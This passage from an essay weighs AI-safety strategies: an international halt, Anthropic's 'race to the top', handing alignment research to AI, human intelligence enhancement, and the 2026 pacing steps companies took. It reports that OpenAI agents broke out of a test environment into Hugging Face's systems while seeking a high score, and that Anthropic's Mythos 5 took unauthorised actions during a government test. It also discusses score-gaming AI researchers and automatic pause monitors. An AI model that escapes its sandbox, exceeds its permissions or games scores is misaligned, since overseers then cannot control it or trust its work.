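| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and the first row seems to describe a halt that is already working. The two researchers acknowledge that a halt would be hard to achieve, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy, because someone must still find a safe way to resume.

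For a pause in AI development to work, the countries with leading AI developers must agree to stop under the same conditions, and each must be able to check that the others have stopped. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explained why this is harder than nuclear arms control. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, its inputs have many ordinary uses, and a country that cheats could take the lead. Governments have built verification systems for other complex technologies, but developing the equipment and trust took decades.

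A halt could backfire if the careful developers stopped and the least careful caught up in secret. Enforcement could also start a war, since a state that refuses to join might treat "reasonable measures" against its data centres as an attack. An agency powerful enough to police computing everywhere might be hard to abolish.

Suppose humanity has a 40% chance of survival on its present path, 80% under a halt to AI development that lasts, and 25% if governments attempt a halt and it collapses. Attempting a halt is then the better choice if it has more than a 27% chance of lasting. If the chance of survival on the present path is 70% instead, the halt would need about an 82% chance of lasting. So people who agree on how likely a halt is to last can still disagree about whether to attempt one, because they differ on how dangerous the present path is.

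A halt is reversible in the sense that governments could lift it, but lifting it would not bring back the people who died waiting for better medicine. The loss would fall mostly on the old and the ill if alignment turned out to be easy, and on everyone if the halt collapsed and a reckless developer won.

Building the Off Switch without yet using it is a more cautious step. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt that AI will be misaligned should want it, because its monitoring would also help against terrorism and other threats. It resembles the reserved land along the Thames, except that the monitoring could be used to spy on people.

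### Whether to sign

Barrett and colleagues tried to set out the treaty decision as heads of government would face it. They were testing a method for showing whether decision-makers understand what they are approving. The method builds on *safety cases*, the structured arguments engineers use to show that a system is safe enough.

Barrett and colleagues divide the central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* into four parts, all of which must be true: current techniques can produce superintelligence, its goals would not protect human survival, it would overpower human oversight, and humanity would get no second chance after the first fatal failure. Before signing the proposed treaty, they add, a government would also need to accept that it is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that countries must adopt it now. They say Yudkowsky and Soares argue for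 these two further claims far less fully.

If each of the first four claims has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, there is a 66% chance that all four are. Adding the two extra claims about the treaty, at 70% each, lowers the chance that all six are true to 32%. A government doesn't need to be certain of all six to sign. If survival is all that counts, it should sign when the treaty is more likely to prevent an extinction than to cause one.

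Barrett and colleagues also list the possible consequences of a wrong decision. Refusing to sign and continuing development could end in extinction. A country that halted could lose the economic, military, scientific and medical benefits of advanced AI and fall behind countries that did not sign or that cheated. Their list leaves out a war over enforcement, which a government would need to add.

They treat signing and refusing as potentially reversible, because a country that signs can withdraw and a country that refuses can sign later. But a country can sign later only if nobody has built a misaligned superintelligence in the meantime. Nobody knows when that would happen, so a refusal could become permanent without warning.

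They acknowledge that their framing of the question leaves out some options. They consider a collective treaty but not what one nation might do alone. They also assume that developers will keep using current training methods, and they don't address catastrophes from AI weaker than superintelligence. A government that thought a safer training method was close might reasonably prefer a short halt to an open-ended ban.

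### Building it in order to steer it

Anthropic is betting that a careful company among the leading developers can make the whole industry safer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic publishes safety techniques that rivals can adopt, and its practices attract staff whom those rivals also want. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice.

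Amodei denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, but he concedes that it works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to "race to the top" on safety standards, and that this encourages other companies to do both. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. If so, spreading them does little to make up for faster AI development.

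In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic with rough numbers. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, and only 60% when somebody else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet.

That comparison also depends on how likely Anthropic is to finish first and how much its presence might speed everyone up. Suppose it has a 50% chance of finishing first. Before accounting for the extra speed, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%, compared with 60% if Anthropic drops out. Staying in is worthwhile only if the extra speed lowers that chance by less than 10 percentage points. If rivals copy enough of Anthropic's practices to raise their own chance from 60% to 65%, that limit rises to 12.5 points. Amodei's recruiting story is evidence that rivals copy some practices,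 but he has a large stake in the answer, and the story doesn't show how much safer the copying makes anyone.

Anthropic can leave the race whenever it likes, and Amodei says it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but it could not undo the acceleration it had already caused. The gains and losses also fall on different people. Anthropic's owners and customers benefit along with everyone else if the bet works, but the victims if it fails include billions of people who had no say in it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) asks who should be setting the pace at all and notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race that Amodei wants to slow.

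This bet may well reduce the danger if the alternative is the same race among less careful companies, but it looks much worse than a halt that Anthropic could have helped bring about. Amodei rejects the comparison with a halt because he considers one infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are large, and that safe development is possible.

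### Handing the alignment research to AI

AI systems already do a growing share of the research at leading companies, so their developers hope they will also solve alignment. Anthropic's June report describes an encouraging experiment in which researchers gave a group of AI agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The lowest expected score was the weak supervisor's own, and the highest was the strong model's after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between them in about a week, and the agents closed 97%.

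If the lower score had been 60 and the upper one 80, the people would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, but used only about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves.

Anthropic adds that the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size commercial models, and that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The second caveat seems more serious. The agents had a score to improve and the researchers had correct answers to check it against, but nobody has such answers for whether a superintelligence's goals are safe.

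During an internal security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, attributed this to the agents seeking a high score rather than to any longer-term scheme, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. An AI that did alignment research and had the same fault would produce work that scored well whether or not it was right, and people would catch its errors only where they could check the work.

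Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck because its AI writes code so quickly. Barrett and colleagues question the plan to have AI solve safety problems unless it also gives human decision-makers the understanding they need.

Errors could then compound. If each generation of AI has a 95% chance of passing on sound goals to the next, the chance that those goals survive ten generations is about 60%. Anthropic says that well-aligned models might find solutions people have missed, or be wise enough to halt development, but that the occasional misalignment in today's models might instead grow as they build their successors, until people lose control. The company says this is one of the things it is least certain about, and that people might not be able to build tools to tell which was happening.

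The risk in this bet depends on how much people delegate to AI. Developers can easily discard a bad research idea, but they may be unable to undo it once they have used it to train the systems that monitor all the others. An AI adds little risk if it only proposes experiments for people to check, but everyone's survival is at stake if it decides whether its successor is safe to launch.

Whether to use AI for safety research also depends on the alternative. If AI speeds up capability research while people do safety work without it, safety will probably fall behind, so using AI for both looks sensible. But if a halt gave human researchers several decades, there would be much less reason to trust AI with the hardest safety work.

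### Smarter people first

Yudkowsky has suggested using a halt in AI development to make some people more intelligent, so that they might solve alignment. Possible methods include choosing embryos by their genes, editing genes and connecting brains to computers. None has yet produced researchers far more able than the best people alive.

Small changes could still matter, because a small shift in a bell curve can greatly change the share of people above a high mark. Raising a group's average IQ by 5 points would nearly triple the share of its members scoring above 145, from 0.13% to 0.38%. That would help if alignment needs more people at the level of today's best researchers, but it might not if alignment needs someone more capable than any human who has ever lived.

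The main obstacle to enhancing human intelligence is time, because a child conceived in 2027 is unlikely to be doing original research before the late 2040s. Superintelligence would arrive about 20 years before then on the forecasts that worry people most. Enhancing adults would be faster, but nobody knows how to do it on the scale required. This bet depends on a long halt in AI development, or on progress being far slower than many forecasters now expect.

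If genetic enhancement failed, it would hurt fewer people than the other bets would if they failed. The procedure could harm children, who would not have consented to it and could not undo it. Some genetic changes would pass to later generations, and rich families might use the technology to increase their advantages. These are strong reasons for caution, but the harms are far less severe than extinction. Enhanced people might also choose to make AI more powerful, which would leave less time to make it safe. As an addition to other plans, the programme is more like a funder backing a project that is unlikely to succeed than a company risking everyone's lives.

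### What companies did in 2026

In the June report, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the time. It expected to pause if other leading developers did so in a way everyone could verify, and it promised research on how to verify this. But it said that one company pausing alone would mostly change which company was in front. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* pointed out that this call for readiness to slow down came from one of AI's fastest-moving companies.

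On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. *How to pace the US frontier*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability.

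akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a saved copy of the list from the first day, counts 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nearly half worked for one company, so the list is weaker evidence of agreement across the industry than its length suggests, but it is hard to dismiss as the work of outsiders.

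The signatories were asking for something like Barnett and Scher's Off Switch, without a promise to use it. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause".

Two companies then paused some of their training. OpenAI did so for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one of them, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pauses the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

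Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face episode might have crossed the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. The company had pledged to stop development at that threshold until it had better controls. At the end of July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the episode had crossed the threshold. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the training pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions.

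In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down. He changed his mind because of the break-in and how much AI had begun to speed up its own development. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He argues that current models are a "gold mine" of such lessons, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This resembles Bostrom's case for developing quickly and pausing late, and it has the same weakness, because the models worth studying can also break out of a test.

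Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He also asked democratic countries to coordinate on the pace of AI, and then to seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. More than 100 employees are moving to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January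 as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

### Cautious, bold or too small?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company's other research continues, so the new model will presumably start late but with six more weeks of improvements. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that may be true commercially.

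Waiting before using new models for research delays AI progress more, because it slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development.

| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, which Amodei proposes as law | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

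These are rough figures from a model of something that has never happened. Anthropic has promised only an experiment, but the figures assume that companies keep to the waiting period throughout the acceleration. For the longer waiting period, they also assume that it applies to every small improvement from January 2027.

Delay is only one measure of these steps. Better protection for a model's weights, the numbers that contain what it has learned, would make it harder for a reckless group to steal the model, which could be worth having even if AI progress slowed by only a few hours. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was just a normal gap between training runs. Outside evaluators with enough access could help answer that.

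All these steps are cautious by the definitions used here, because they are small, mostly familiar and easy to reverse, and none is likely to make things much worse. They look too small to work as a slowdown, even by Amodei's own account of what is needed. If safety requires an extra year, a delay of two to four weeks provides 4% to 8% of that time.

Lifland thinks AI development would need to slow down for many years. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, the United States could not slow down for years by itself without losing its lead. Lifland therefore wants a bolder plan, in which the United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined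 to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

Much of the disagreement is about how long alignment will take. If one more year is enough, Amodei's plan might provide it without a treaty, as long as governments adopt the stronger version. If alignment takes ten years, the plan mostly changes who is ahead when things go wrong. But an early American pause could also fail, because the United States could lose months of its short lead without persuading anyone. Lifland's fallback limits that loss if somebody decides in advance what counts as a failed negotiation.

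The small steps do give companies some practice. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly for that practice, because a company that has never held back a finished model may find it hard to start when the stakes are higher.

### Different bets for different actors

Nobody knows which bet is right, so it seems sensible for different people to make different ones. MIRI can work towards a treaty while other researchers study alignment or human intelligence and companies test ways of slowing down. If they all chose the same plan and it turned out to be wrong, nobody would be working on an alternative.

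A portfolio of bets works best when the bets can fail independently. Suppose three research programmes each have an independent 10% chance of solving alignment, given enough time. The chance that at least one succeeds is 27%. But if all three need ten more years, and there is only a 20% chance of having that long, their combined chance falls to 5.4%. Adding a fourth programme would raise it to 6.9%, while doubling the chance of having ten years would raise it to 10.8%. When time is short, a research portfolio may therefore gain more from diplomacy that secures extra time than from another research idea.

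Some bets conflict with each other. For example, research on human intelligence needs decades, and every company that speeds up the AI race leaves less time for it.

The employees who signed the July statement work for companies that are building frontier AI and using it for alignment research, and they are also asking governments for the means to stop. These two bets are consistent if they would really use those means. That would be easier to believe if the companies had agreed to triggers for stopping that outsiders would judge.

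No one chooses the mix of bets for humanity as a whole. Each actor tends to choose the bet that suits its skills and interests, so companies that sell AI bet on building it. Governments could partly correct this by funding work that no company will profit from, such as ways to detect secret training. They could also require a company that wants to go faster to show that the benefits outweigh the harm of leaving everyone else less time to carry out their plans.
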